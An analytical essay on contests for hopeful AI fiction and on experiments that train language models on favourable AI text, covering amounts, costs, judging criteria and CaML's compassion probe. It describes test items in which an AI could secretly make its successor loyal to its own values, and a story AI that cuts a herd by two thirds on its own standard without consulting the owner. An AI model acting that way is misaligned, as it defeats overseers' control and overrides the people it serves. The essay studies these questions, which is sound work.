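The website, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, advised writers to use particular cases and named mechanisms instead of general principles, and to show the AI reasoning through a difficult moral question, including where it is unsure. It encouraged them to write about a wide range of beings, from farm animals and sea life to digital minds and beings whose consciousness is uncertain, because stranger scenarios cover less explored ground. It also advised them to stay inside the fictional world and never mention training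 data or the project, so that each piece could stand alone as publishable writing.

Dearnaley's brief called for a faultless AI and a fixed phrase for developers, whereas Hyperstition for Good wanted visible doubt and no sign of the story's purpose. A reliable hero can be dull, and the competition's brief partly solves this problem because an AI that has to weigh one animal's interests against another's gives the writer a plot without turning bad. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of character has the better effect on a model.

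CaML's *Selected Stories* dataset contains the competition's six prize-winning entries. It is dedicated to the public domain under CC0, but readers have to log in and accept conditions before they can open the files. CaML asked early users to keep the stories confidential until 1 June 2026, when the public announcement was due. It also set up a main dataset of competition submissions in the same format.

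One of the six is "The Uncertainty Log". Its author posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Hyperstition for Good winner the uncertainty log*, with a note that Claude had written almost all of it. In the story, a sceptical European Union inspector visits a goat farm in the south of France that is managed by an AI called BERGER. The farm is licensed for 340 goats but keeps only 112, because BERGER wants to be at least 95% confident that every goat is having a good life, and it can't see well enough into parts of the eastern pasture to be that confident about more goats.

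BERGER gives the inspector a list of eleven areas where its data may be incomplete or misleading. It also keeps a log of questions it can't answer, such as whether goats get bored and whether it could tell a contented goat from one that has given up. Each entry records what BERGER did about the question. In entry 203, it asks whether it is the right entity to make these decisions at all and requests a review by three outside scientists. The inspector leaves determined to recommend stricter standards.

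The story follows the competition's advice very closely. Its AI works through hard questions with numbers and procedures, and nothing in the text hints at the story's purpose. Developers would also want a model to learn BERGER's candour about its limits. But the AI has cut the herd by two thirds to satisfy a standard it apparently set for itself, and nobody in the story asks what the farm's owner thinks. Most people would probably forgive this because the goats are happy, but a developer would have to ask whether a model might learn from the story to put its own moral standards ahead of its instructions.

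When the organisers submitted *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)* to LessWrong, the forum automatically rejected it, citing a ban on text that a language model had written, helped to write or edited. The submitted version ended by acknowledging help from Claude. The same ban would presumably keep the generator's stories out of Dearnaley's collection on LessWrong.

### An offer to the laboratories

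Brazilek and Tidmarsh planned to assemble the stories into packets of midtraining data and offer these directly to AI companies, because CaML did not want to rely on developers finding the stories online. They promise the full corpus in their summary but later mention only the best-scoring pieces. It is therefore unclear whether low-scoring entries would be included, which would affect how much checking a developer needed to do. CaML's *Our Research* describes the aim as the "first and only" midtraining corpus for animals and digital minds.

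CaML prefers midtraining because it doubts that post-training will make a model care about animals in a lasting way. It has some evidence for this from small models. In an experiment it reported in March 2026, CaML had one model revise its own answers according to a written constitution that favoured all sentient beings, and gave a similar model midtraining on documents instead. The midtrained model scored 0.358 on a test of how AI systems treat animals, against 0.305 for the other. The gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. In later work, midtraining on text about animal welfare raised scores by 11 percentage points more than midtraining on comparable text about urban density. It also made the model more compassionate towards humans, and the effect survived further training in following instructions.

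CaML has also tested whether what a model learns carries over to beings that the training documents never mention. In April 2025 it asked models about cows and an invented creature, the Pardimulon. The original model treated Pardimulons as the main sufferers in 9 of 20 answers, and CaML's version did so in 19. The evidence on digital minds is much weaker. The original model considered their wellbeing in 5 of 50 answers, and the retrained one did so in 9. CaML called this "excellent evidence", but a difference of four answers could easily be luck. Half of the competition was about digital minds, so a developer would have good reason to ask for a larger test.

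These 2025 experiments, a year before the competition, used documents that CaML had generated itself. They support the general method of training a model on compassionate text. To learn whether the contest added anything, CaML would need to train one model on the entries and another on an equal amount of its usual synthetic text. The comparison could also show whether human prompts bring the diversity the organisers hoped for.

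CaML reports on its funding page, *Compassion in Machine Learning*, that it has made many contacts at leading AI companies, so it at least has people to approach. Its offer is also unusually convenient, since a developer would get a collection on one subject in a consistent format without having to search the web for it.

### A contest for human writers only

A smaller contest that spring, *Hyperstition for Animals*, required people to write every word without AI assistance. It offered ten $100 prizes for essays on why AI systems will or should care about animals, with a deadline of 30 April 2026. People could enter as many essays as they wanted. The rules set a limit of 1,700 words, though the same page also gave it as 2,000.

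Only part of the brief concerned fiction. Entrants could describe a future in which AI protects animals, but they could also argue that sentience matters or that indifference to animals is a failure of intelligence. A winner writing to the shorter limit would earn about six cents a word, close to MIRI's original rate. But MIRI offered to pay for every acceptable run up to its limit, while this contest would pay no one below tenth place.

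The organisers promised to publish every essay on the open web, where they expected AI companies to collect it. They told entrants that their words "are absorbed" and that this "isn't speculation". That was too confident, since publishing an essay doesn't oblige any developer to train on it.

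## How much text do people write, and how much would it take to change a model?

People have written so little hopeful AI fiction that a developer might train on every story from every contest so far and see no change in its model. Experiments give some idea of how much text it takes to change a model's behaviour. Nearly all of them used synthetic text, which researchers can generate in any quantity.

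### Fifteen million documents

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making it far smaller than commercial models. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

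The team trained one model on this text unfiltered. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of all tokens, or 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The AIs behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

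The team measured the results with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them bad but tempting. In one question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote documents about AIs in similar situations. Each question got about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly, which made nearly 15 million documents of roughly 550 words each. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots, and they gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option.

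The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The team produced no documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The rate on these questions still fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Filtering helped less, with rates of 31% on the main questions and 22% on the held-back ones. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate on the main questions to 51% but didn't change it on the held-back ones. Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add good stories.

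The effect also persisted after post-training, which was the same for every model. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose badly 9% of the time and the one trained on ordinary text 34%. Without that instruction, the figures were 13% and 35%. Oddly, the model trained on documents about bad AIs also chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text, at 27% without the instruction, which suggests that the link between a model's training text and its behavior after post-training is not simple.

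These results have several limits. Random guessing would produce the bad choice half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to chance. The models were too weak to carry out long tasks, and the test recorded only which of two options they picked. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. The documents also covered the same kinds of danger as the questions, including the held-back questions. In a separate experiment, the documents did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly harmful examples. Training on the good documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

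### Five thousand novels, forty thousand stories

Tice and colleagues also tested fiction that Aaron Silverbook supplied. He and a co-founder were already working on a publishing house for AI-written fiction when Astral Codex Ten gave him the $5,000 grant for his novels, and the money went towards computing.

The models that wrote the novels were bad at ending them at the right point. In his first progress report, Aaron Silverbook explained that they lost track of which plot threads they had opened, so the stories drifted into blandness. He therefore gave them existing plots. One novel, for example, retells *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". For about 2,000 novels, he asked chatbots to summarise popular out-of-copyright fiction beat by beat. This often confused the models, so he took the other 3,000 plots from WikiPlots, a collection of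 plot summaries. Each novel also got three random storytelling conventions from the website TV Tropes, and the models had several pages of writing advice to follow.

Silverbook's next collection left AI out of the stories. The idea was to invent a kind of being with no bad reputation in the training corpus, write stories in which it was always good, and then tell the model that it was one of those beings. His second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about angelic helpers with the placeholder name "XXF". The settings include ancient Egypt, Song Dynasty China and the Great Depression, and the helper might be an adviser, a village elder or a random member of the household. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to dramatise, such as minimising the risk of human extinction,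 which seemed to need an apocalyptic villain.

Tice and colleagues added 5,219 of the novel-length works (881 million tokens) to one model's midtraining and 28,872 stories about the invented being (346 million tokens) to another's. Both models did much worse on the misalignment questions than one trained on the synthetic documents. The team described the fiction results as negative, with one partial exception: models trained on the stories about the invented being, then told they were one, chose misaligned answers less often than the ordinary model. But the researchers had also filtered discussion of AI out of the rest of these models' training text, which lowers the rate by itself, so this comparison overstates the stories' effect.

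The novels contained more tokens than the 500 million of synthetic documents used in midtraining, so a lack of text was not the problem. Tice and colleagues suspect that too little of the text in fiction is about how an AI behaves. Most of a novel describes scenery, plot and other people, whereas their documents were almost entirely about what an AI did and why. Unlike the stories, the documents also resembled the test questions. A small model may be unable to apply a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about sabotaging its successor.

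Silverbook drew a similar lesson. He called the result for the invented being mildly positive, but reported that stories seemed "tentatively less effective" than dense text repeating that the angels are always good and that the model is one of them. He suspected that his stories, though too repetitive for people to enjoy, were not nearly repetitive enough for training a model, and he suggested next trying the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers. The results left him "a bit more pessimistic" about using fiction to give an AI its character.

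Anthropic had better results with much less fiction. Its first experiment used 14 million tokens of stories. Kutasov and colleagues also tested about 12,000 stories totalling some 30 million tokens, about a thirtieth as much text as the novels. Adding these stories to a set of other documents about Claude's constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

These stories averaged under 2,000 words, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. They described the character's reasoning and feelings, and showed it handling self-criticism, setting boundaries and staying calm under pressure. Anthropic also used more capable models and tested them on longer tasks. Any of these differences could explain why its stories worked better. Kutasov and colleagues were unsure what made the stories effective, and thought any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked just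 as well.

The negative result therefore applies to long, diffuse fiction and small models. If the fiction's diffuseness explains the result, a sponsor should ask for short pieces that closely follow an AI as it makes a decision, a narrower request than most contests have made.

### What a few thousand documents can do

CaML, which ran the Hyperstition for Good competition, has worked with much smaller amounts of text. In June 2025, it trained versions of a model on 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 synthetic documents about compassion, then gave each some ordinary further training. Scores on a test of how AI systems treat animals rose with the number of documents, but the first few thousand produced most of the improvement. This favours small collections.

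*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reported a larger effect and a serious weakness. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on roughly 3,000 documents, scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare. A similar model, trained on questions and compassionate answers, scored 40%. The comparison doesn't show that documents are the better format, because the question-and-answer model learned from only 0.19 million tokens and the document model learned from 5.12 million.

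Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both models on ordinary examples of following instructions, unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents scored 48% and the other 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, so a developer could easily erase the benefit without meaning to.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the effect survived post-training on more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. They added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before that training. But Tice and colleagues also used about a thousand times as many tokens, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately. If the effect lasts because of quantity, a few thousand stories would be enough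 to produce a striking test result but not to change a finished product.

In another experiment, CaML compared documents stating that AI assistants naturally care about animals with documents praising concern for animals without mentioning AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate. A story about a kind farmer may therefore do less to make a model compassionate than one about a kind AI on a farm, even if the farmer story is better.

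### No one has tested human stories

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on hopeful AI fiction written by people and measured how the model changed. Language models wrote the novels, the stories about angelic beings, Anthropic's stories and CaML's documents.

The closest evidence comes from the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining*. A blocklist removed ordinary web text, much of it presumably written by people, from the training data, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. This suggests that what people write about AI does affect models. But the filter removed news, research and discussion as well as fiction, and no text was added, so the result can't show what adding a collection of good human stories would do.

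A model learns to predict the next token whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so it isn't obvious that the author matters. Human stories might work better because they are more varied, or worse because good writers digress. For now, we can only assume that a human story works about as well as a machine-written one of the same length and subject, and then estimate how much people write.

### The supply

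In his grant proposal, Silverbook guessed that a training corpus holds about a trillion words. He put science fiction at 10 billion words or fewer, and fiction about AI at perhaps a billion. He thought the AI misbehaves in about 70% of that, leaving about 300 million words in which it behaves well. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so 3,000 books would double that amount for about $7,000.

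These figures are all guesses, and they cover only fiction. Models also learn about AI from news, research papers and arguments on forums. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.3% of the web text, or about 35 billion words. Many of the flagged documents probably mention AI only in passing, but fiction still seems to be a small part of the text about AI that models are trained on, so doubling the favourable fiction would probably change the overall mix only slightly.

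Silverbook estimates that his novels more than tripled the world's supply of favourable AI fiction. They are almost certainly the same set that Tice and colleagues used, in which case they contain about 660 million words. The stories about angelic beings added about 400 million more.

Contests for human writers produce much less text. AI Fables drew at most 40 entries of under 6,000 words each, so it produced less than 240,000 words, which is under a thousandth of 300 million. Many of those entries were warnings. The 144 teams in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest could each submit up to 2,000 words of fiction, or 288,000 words altogether. All the fiction from both contests would fit into about five of Silverbook's novels.

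The Future Vision XPRIZE may have collected much more, and its rules barred AI from writing the script. The prose outlines from its 2,500 entries could be up to twelve pages each, or 12 million words in total at 400 words a page. The actual total is probably well below that, since not everyone would have used all twelve pages and many entries weren't about AI. The outlines also summarise stories instead of telling them, which could be an advantage if density matters as much as Tice and colleagues suspect.

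### The price

The usual benchmark for short fiction pay is the minimum professional rate set by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA). SFWA raised it to eight cents a word (SFWA, 2019) and uses the same figure in a later December market report. Some magazines pay more, such as Strange Horizons, which pays ten cents.

The Visible Thoughts Project is a second benchmark, because it was set up to buy text for training. MIRI first offered about 6.7 cents a word, and later roughly half that.

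The table below applies these rates to the amounts of text in the experiments, counting a token as three quarters of a word. The last column uses Silverbook's estimate of $7,000 for 300 million words.

| Amount of text | Words | At 8 cents a word | At 6.7 cents a word | By machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI Fables entries, at most | 240,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $6 |
| Documents in the animal welfare test by Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 3.8 million | $310,000 | $260,000 | $90 |
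| First set of stories tested by Kutasov and colleagues | 10.5 million | $840,000 | $700,000 | $250 |
| Their 12,000 later stories | 22.5 million | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | $530 |
| Doubling favourable fiction, as estimated by Silverbook | 300 million | $24 million | $20 million | $7,000 |
| Late dose of documents used by Tice and colleagues | 375 million | $30 million | $25 million | $8,800 |
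| Their full dose | 4.1 billion | $330 million | $275 million | $96,000 |

The estimated prices for machine-written text may be too low. Silverbook later described his $5,000 as "a useful drop in the bucket" towards generating about a billion tokens, so the full cost was higher. Even at ten times the estimate, machine-written text would be hundreds of times cheaper than human writing.

No charity is likely to pay people to write the larger amounts, but the smaller ones look much more affordable. Commissioning as many words as Anthropic used in its first story experiment would cost $840,000 at the professional rate, which is less than MIRI offered for Visible Thoughts and about a quarter of what XPRIZE put up for films. That experiment substantially reduced misbehaviour in a capable model. The argument that people can't write enough is therefore weaker than a comparison with 300 million words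 suggests, provided a developer agrees to train on the stories directly.

Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. MIRI's estimate of 20 author-years for 30 million words was mostly for working notes that nobody had to polish. If a fiction writer finishes 1,000 good words a day, 250 days a year, it would take 42 writers a year to match Anthropic's first set of stories, and 1,200 to produce 300 million words. At eight cents a word, each would earn $20,000 before tax, which few experienced authors could live on. Reading all 300 million words, at 250 words a minute, would then take ten people a year of full-time work.

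### Making a small collection go further

A sponsor with only a contest's worth of good stories could try to increase their effect on a model by repeating them, using them late in training, or having a language model write variations on them.

Some evidence supports repetition, but mostly the repetition of ideas. Brazilek and Tidmarsh reused phrases such as "sentient beings" and "optimal outcomes" in documents spread across 40 fields and 50 institutions. They thought the repeated phrases would strengthen the association and the varied settings would help the model apply it widely. Repeating the same forty stories would supply the repeated phrases but not the varied settings. To match Anthropic's 14 million tokens, a developer would have to show a model the whole AI Fables collection at least 44 times. Matching the amount of text used late in training in *Alignment Pretraining* would take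 more than 1,500 repetitions. A model might memorise the stories without learning from them, much as Kutasov and colleagues worried that Claude might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it.

The case for using text late in training is stronger. In one version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues saved the synthetic documents for the final billion tokens before post-training, where they made up half the text. After post-training, this model chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that had received about ten times as many documents throughout training. A model that received the smaller quantity spread through midtraining chose badly 24% of the time. Misalignment rates also tended to settle fairly early in midtraining, which suggests that much less text might have been enough.

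*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from work on models' intended values. Anthropic researchers and fellows took models that had finished pretraining and trained them on synthetic documents about the specification they were meant to follow. This substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tasks. It also affected what the models learned next, so two models with identical later training could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications.

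Other researchers argue for starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they added short moral reflections to 10% of the documents in a corpus from the start of pretraining. Attempts to make the resulting model break its rules succeeded 1.7% of the time, 63% less often than with an ordinary model. In later work on models of up to 3 billion parameters, adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining made the models follow a constitution less well. If that holds for larger models, late training needs less text but has a shallower effect. A contest couldn't supply a tenth of a corpus, so late training remains the only realistic choice for human-written stories.

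To change a model, researchers have so far still used hundreds of times more text than a contest produces. Choosing better text could shrink the gap further. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists temptation. They later got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives a user thoughtful advice about an ethical dilemma. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better. Claude wrote this text too, and it was conversations, not stories. Still, 3 million tokens is only about 2.25 million words, and paying people to write that much would cost $180,000 at the professional rate.

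The third option is to use human stories as seeds. For about $250, a language model could write 44 variations on each of 40 stories, changing the setting, characters and form, and produce as much text as Anthropic's first set. Anthropic's researchers started with even less. They showed a model Claude's constitution and asked for a story whose AI embodied it. For Anthropic's other documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and then wrote and revised documents of each kind.

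Readers of Astral Codex Ten sent Silverbook about 200 plot suggestions. He thought some were good, but most gave the model too little guidance about the beginning, middle and end, so he used existing plots for the rest. A finished story is a more useful seed because it supplies that structure, and it can also contain a premise that a language model would be unlikely to think of.

But the more variations a model writes, the less the sponsor gets of whatever was distinctive in the human prose. The choice of model matters too. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models the same instructions, documents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47%, while those from Grok and Claude models led to 37% and 38%. They trained only once on each set, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

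A developer could cheaply test whether human-written seeds are worth using. It would generate two collections of equal size, one from forty human stories and the other from forty outlines by a language model, and train a copy of the same model on each. At Silverbook's prices, both collections together would cost about $500, far less than the training.

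## How are the stories judged, and are they any good?

A sponsor who wants forty human stories for a training set needs a way to choose them. Organisers have judged hopeful AI fiction in three quite different ways, and a story that does well by one standard can easily fail another. Human judges look for a believable world and a good piece of work. Dearnaley's criteria for role-model fiction are almost entirely about how the AI character behaves. Hyperstition for Good scored its entries automatically with the compassion probe.

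### What human judges wanted

The judges of the 2022 worldbuilding contest wanted worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. The Future of Life Institute told entrants that their worlds had to be "believable and internally consistent" but did not have to be the most probable ones, which left them free to be as hopeful as they could. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* adds that the parts of an entry should fit together. For example, a short story might explain an institution from the written answers. Skipping years in the timeline would count against an entry, and including fewer than ten would disqualify it.

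On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre described a really good world as one that people feel they could be in, with rules firm enough that anything out of place would surprise them, as something from *Star Trek* would in *Star Wars*. These criteria favour invention and consistency and give little weight to prose. The judges could reward craft separately with discretionary prizes. Aguirre gave the example of a film the judges loved from a world that had not otherwise won.

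Readers also talked mostly about ideas. Wagner, himself a finalist, picked four favourites from the twenty, including his own. He liked one for its professional good sense. In another, a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside people and makes them healthier and cleverer, while humanity settles its long-term future in hive minds orbiting the sun. He liked a third for its pessimism about human motives and institutions, and its short story was the only one he called beautifully written.

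Wagner's favourites seem to have included all three worlds that won the top prizes. This is a modest sign that informed readers agree about which worlds are good, although he was bound to pick his own and the judges considered public feedback when ranking the finalists. The Future of Life Institute later praised "Core Central" for its realistic "multipolarity and messiness", meaning that power has several centres and nothing is too neat. It attributed this to seven academics having to agree on a world as they went along.

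The best worlds therefore gave the judges what they wanted. It is harder to say whether the stories set in them are good fiction, because hardly anyone seems to have reviewed them as fiction.

### Nine rules for an AI character

Dearnaley's full list has nine rules:

1. The character is not human. It may be an AI or a robot or, in a fantasy, something like an angel, a golem or a guardian spirit. It did not evolve; somebody created it for its society or otherwise provided it.
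2. Its nature never causes a problem or a plot twist. It doesn't break down or rebel, even if people treat it badly.
3. It is much more intelligent and capable than almost any human around it. It can be uncertain or wrong, but it never makes a stupid mistake, or one that happens only because the plot needs it.
4. It is wiser and more moral than almost everyone else, by the standards of its own society. It knows and loves every member of that society equally, as a grandparent might.
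5. It is selfless. It values its own survival only as a means of helping others, and seeks power only for that purpose. Nobody praises it for this or seriously doubts it.
6. It always behaves as its introduction describes. If the story introduces it as honest, it tells no white lies. A character that might tell one needs a different description, such as "wise".
7. The introduction uses the phrase "aligned to", followed by the people or values that the character serves.
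8. Nobody can manipulate it emotionally. Flattery and bribes don't make it love anyone more, and insults don't make it love anyone less.
9. It never faces a powerful enemy of its own kind. An angel may fight a dragon but not a demon, because demons are fallen angels. If two such characters serve different societies, they try to make peace and turn the societies into allies.

An editor could check most of these requirements without any literary taste, so they are practical for sorting a large number of entries. Applying them would also rule out much of what contests have rewarded. Rapple's TAI, who loves every soul and has people's trust, comes close to passing. Core Central, which is too alien to talk to, would struggle to meet the requirement to love everyone individually. In "The Uncertainty Log", the AI farm manager lists things it doesn't know, which is acceptable because Dearnaley allows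 uncertainty. But the story's visitor is a sceptical inspector, and Dearnaley wanted anyone who doubts the AI's selflessness to feel silly soon afterwards.

The fifth rule is the most debatable. It lets the character gather power and resources as long as its motives are pure. Readers know the motives are pure because the author says so, but nobody can check a real model's motives that way. A developer might well keep the other eight rules and replace this one with a rule that the character turns down power it doesn't need.

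### Finding a plot when the AI is reliable

Dearnaley knew that a character like this would cut most plots short, and he left writers to find a plot where that doesn't happen. Aguirre described fiction's related habit of having dystopia usually come from somebody's attempt at utopia. Writers and readers are so used to this that he found it almost hard to imagine a simply good world.

One solution is to use little plot. Dearnaley wanted plenty of "slice of life" material, and the worldbuilding contest's day-in-the-life stories fit that description. A story that simply shows a pleasant place can hold a reader's attention for a thousand words, but probably not for a whole novel.

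Another approach is to let people cause the trouble. Wagner's team started from "fractious politics", lawless competition between states and a fumbled response to pandemics. In the world with the fungus, some of the trouble is a rumour, told in retreats where nobody uses screens, that the organism derives from a flesh-eating one. The author explained in a comment that it doesn't. Dearnaley also suggested natural disasters and powerful enemies of some other kind. All these plots keep the AI good, but they can also leave it in the background. That matters for training, because Tice and colleagues suspected this was why the novels they tested had failed.

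A moral dilemma keeps the AI at the centre of the story. In "Aura and Elias", which the independent researcher Anuar Contreras Malagón wrote himself and submitted to Hyperstition for Good, an AI has to decide whether to run a poison test on 200 monkeys to get data for treating a brain cancer in children. It goes ahead, names each death and refuses to console itself with the thought that it had no choice. The story has plenty of conflict and no villain. But a dilemma worth reading about has no answer that everybody accepts, so the AI will do something that many readers think is wrong. Dearnaley wanted behaviour that most people in the character's own culture would agree was aligned, and few of the dilemmas that make good stories allow for that.

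### A score from inside a model

Hyperstition for Good set no limit on entries, so its organisers could hardly read them all. *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)* describes the compassion probe as a supplement to human judgement that could work at that scale. The website showed each piece's score, ranked the pieces on a leaderboard and offered the prize money for the highest-scoring ones.

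*Compassion Probe V7 (Style-Controlled)* (CaML Research, 2026) describes one version of the probe. The competition may have used another version, but the principle is the same. CaML generated 106 pairs of short answers to questions about animals. Both answers in a pair have the same length and neutral academic tone, but one concerns the animal's welfare and the other its usefulness. In a pair about fish, one answer points out that painkillers reduce signs of stress, which suggests that fish feel pain. The other says that calmer fish have better flesh, which is good for business.

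CaML then ran the answers through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. In this model each list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. CaML used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the probe, which is the direction in that space that best separates the welfare answers from the usefulness answers.

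To score a new text, CaML's code runs it through the same model and takes the activations at the last token. If *h* is that list of numbers and *d* is the direction, scaled to a length of one, then

score = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

A higher score means that the text lies further towards the welfare side. A negative score means that it lies on the usefulness side.

At the layer CaML recommends, the probe sorted about 98% of the paired answers correctly. It did less well on more natural text. When Llama answered questions from CaML's benchmark on the treatment of animals, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the benchmark's, which is much better than chance but accounts for only about 18% of the variation between answers. CaML warns that the probe measures how a text discusses animals, not how a model would act. The probe is also poor at detecting whether a text treats harm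 to a thousand animals as worse than harm to one.

CaML built this version of the probe from short academic answers about animals, but the competition took essays and stories, and covered digital minds as well as animals. CaML cautions in its notes that the probe may not carry over to other kinds of compassion. Using the activations at the last token is also riskier for a story than for a paragraph, because a writer could move the score a good deal by changing only the ending, even though those activations carry information from earlier in the text.

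### What scores well

Contreras Malagón published the most detailed criticism of the probe in 2026, while the competition was running. He compared seven texts: four he had produced with the competition's generator, the anonymous piece then at the top of the leaderboard, and two he had written himself. He also described the piece in second place.

| Text | Who or what wrote it | Score |
|---|---|---|
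| "When Machines See Us Dying", top of the leaderboard | Generator | 50.16 |
| 251 words repeating terms such as "compassion" and "suffering", second place | Not stated | 48.78 |
| Personal narrative | Generator | 37.39 |
| Academic essay | Generator | 37.07 |
| Poetic piece | Generator | 32.78 |
| Journalistic piece | Generator | 25.23 |
| "The Solitude of the Goddess", in the style of a liturgy | Contreras Malagón | 21.98 |
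| "Aura and Elias" | Contreras Malagón | 20.63 |

He concluded that the probe favours machine-written prose over human prose, repeated keywords over ideas, and stories that resolve their tensions over stories that leave them open.

Seven texts from one tester can't establish the claim about human writing. If authorship made no difference, the two human texts would get the two lowest scores about one time in 21, or one in 15 without the leaderboard piece, which was included because it scored high. The tester also wrote both human texts, and his style is unusual. "Aura and Elias" is about an AI that runs a poison test on 200 monkeys, so a probe for concern about animal welfare arguably ought to give it a low score, however serious the story is.

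His own scores don't support the claim about tension either. He describes "The Solitude of the Goddess" as resolving all of its tensions and "Aura and Elias" as leaving its central tension open, yet they scored within two points of each other.

The repetitive text is much better evidence, because one example is enough to show that a weak piece can score highly. Contreras Malagón found no concrete image or real dilemma in it, yet it ranked above nearly everything else in the competition. The filter that checked whether prompts were on topic rejected his first prompt, then accepted the same idea once he added the right vocabulary. Another user submitted the same paragraph at least nine times under nonsense titles, and the gallery displayed them all. The leaderboard was public and attempts were unlimited, so entrants could easily learn what raised a score.

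The organisers do not appear to have replied to his post, which had no comments by May 2026. They could fairly answer that they had promised to use the probe alongside human judgement, while his conclusion assumes they select texts by score alone. CaML released the six winning entries and the amount each one won, without explaining how it chose them. "The Uncertainty Log" contains awkward questions and pages of doubt, and doesn't look like it won by repeating keywords, so somebody may well have read the finalists. Anyone assembling the rest of the corpus would have thousands of words to read for every prize-winner, and would be more tempted to rely on the score.

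### Does good writing help a model learn?

The competition's website, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, included the advice that "Nuance matters more than conclusions." Research from CaML itself suggests almost the opposite. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, built 1,000 pairs of very short passages about animals. Each pair covered the same topic but differed in one feature of style, such as emotional language or first-person narration. For each of ten features, they trained small models on 100 passages that had it and, separately, on 100 that didn't. They then asked each model questions, such as whether octopus farms are acceptable, and compared the probabilities it assigned to answers favourable and unfavourable to animals.

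Seven features moved the models towards the favourable answers, though not all of the effects were statistically significant in the larger model. These features included moral vocabulary and telling events in order as a story instead of listing disconnected facts. Two features had the opposite effect in both models: hedging and concrete sensory description, such as a rescuer feeling the cold steel of a vent and hearing an animal's claws scrape against the metal.

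Creative writing teachers tell students to show, not tell. Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to do roughly the opposite, because a vivid scene or a hedged claim doesn't tell the reader what to think. "The Uncertainty Log" would do poorly on both counts. *Hyperstition for Good Winner* opens with young goats leaping over a stone wall, one of them with a twist that "served no purpose Margaux could identify except joy". This good detail shows the inspector that the goats are happy before anybody tells her. But the sentence ends on an emotion word, which should help according to the same research.

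I would be wrong to treat these results as rules for fiction.

Each model trained on only 100 passages of about 140 characters, and the passages were about animals, not fictional AIs. Both models favoured animals before the training. In the smaller one, only three features raised that preference above its starting point, and most of the others lowered it, though by less than their opposites did. The hedging took the form of phrases such as "possibly trapped". The experiment didn't cover characters who weigh a hard question carefully and then reach a clear decision, which is different from this kind of hedging.

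The essay *Machining Friction* argues that hopeful stories for training don't have to be good as stories. They only have to carry a beneficial pattern that a model can generalise. Its author guesses that the texts in one successful experiment were "mind-numbingly dull". The evidence so far mostly fits that view. Kutasov and colleagues found that quality mattered a great deal in their training conversations, but by quality they meant how closely Claude's answers followed its constitution, not how well they were written.

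No published experiment seems to have separated the quality of the writing from the quality of the AI character's decisions and reasoning. That would take two sets of stories in which the same AI makes the same decisions for the same reasons, one set well written and the other flat. In *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)*, the organisers promise a corpus "curated for quality, not just volume", but until somebody runs that experiment, it's unclear which kind of quality they should select for. Letting a chatbot choose wouldn't answer the question. ChatGPT rated the stories in the Hyperstition Unslop contest very highly, while The Common Reader thought they were not slop but "not especially good".

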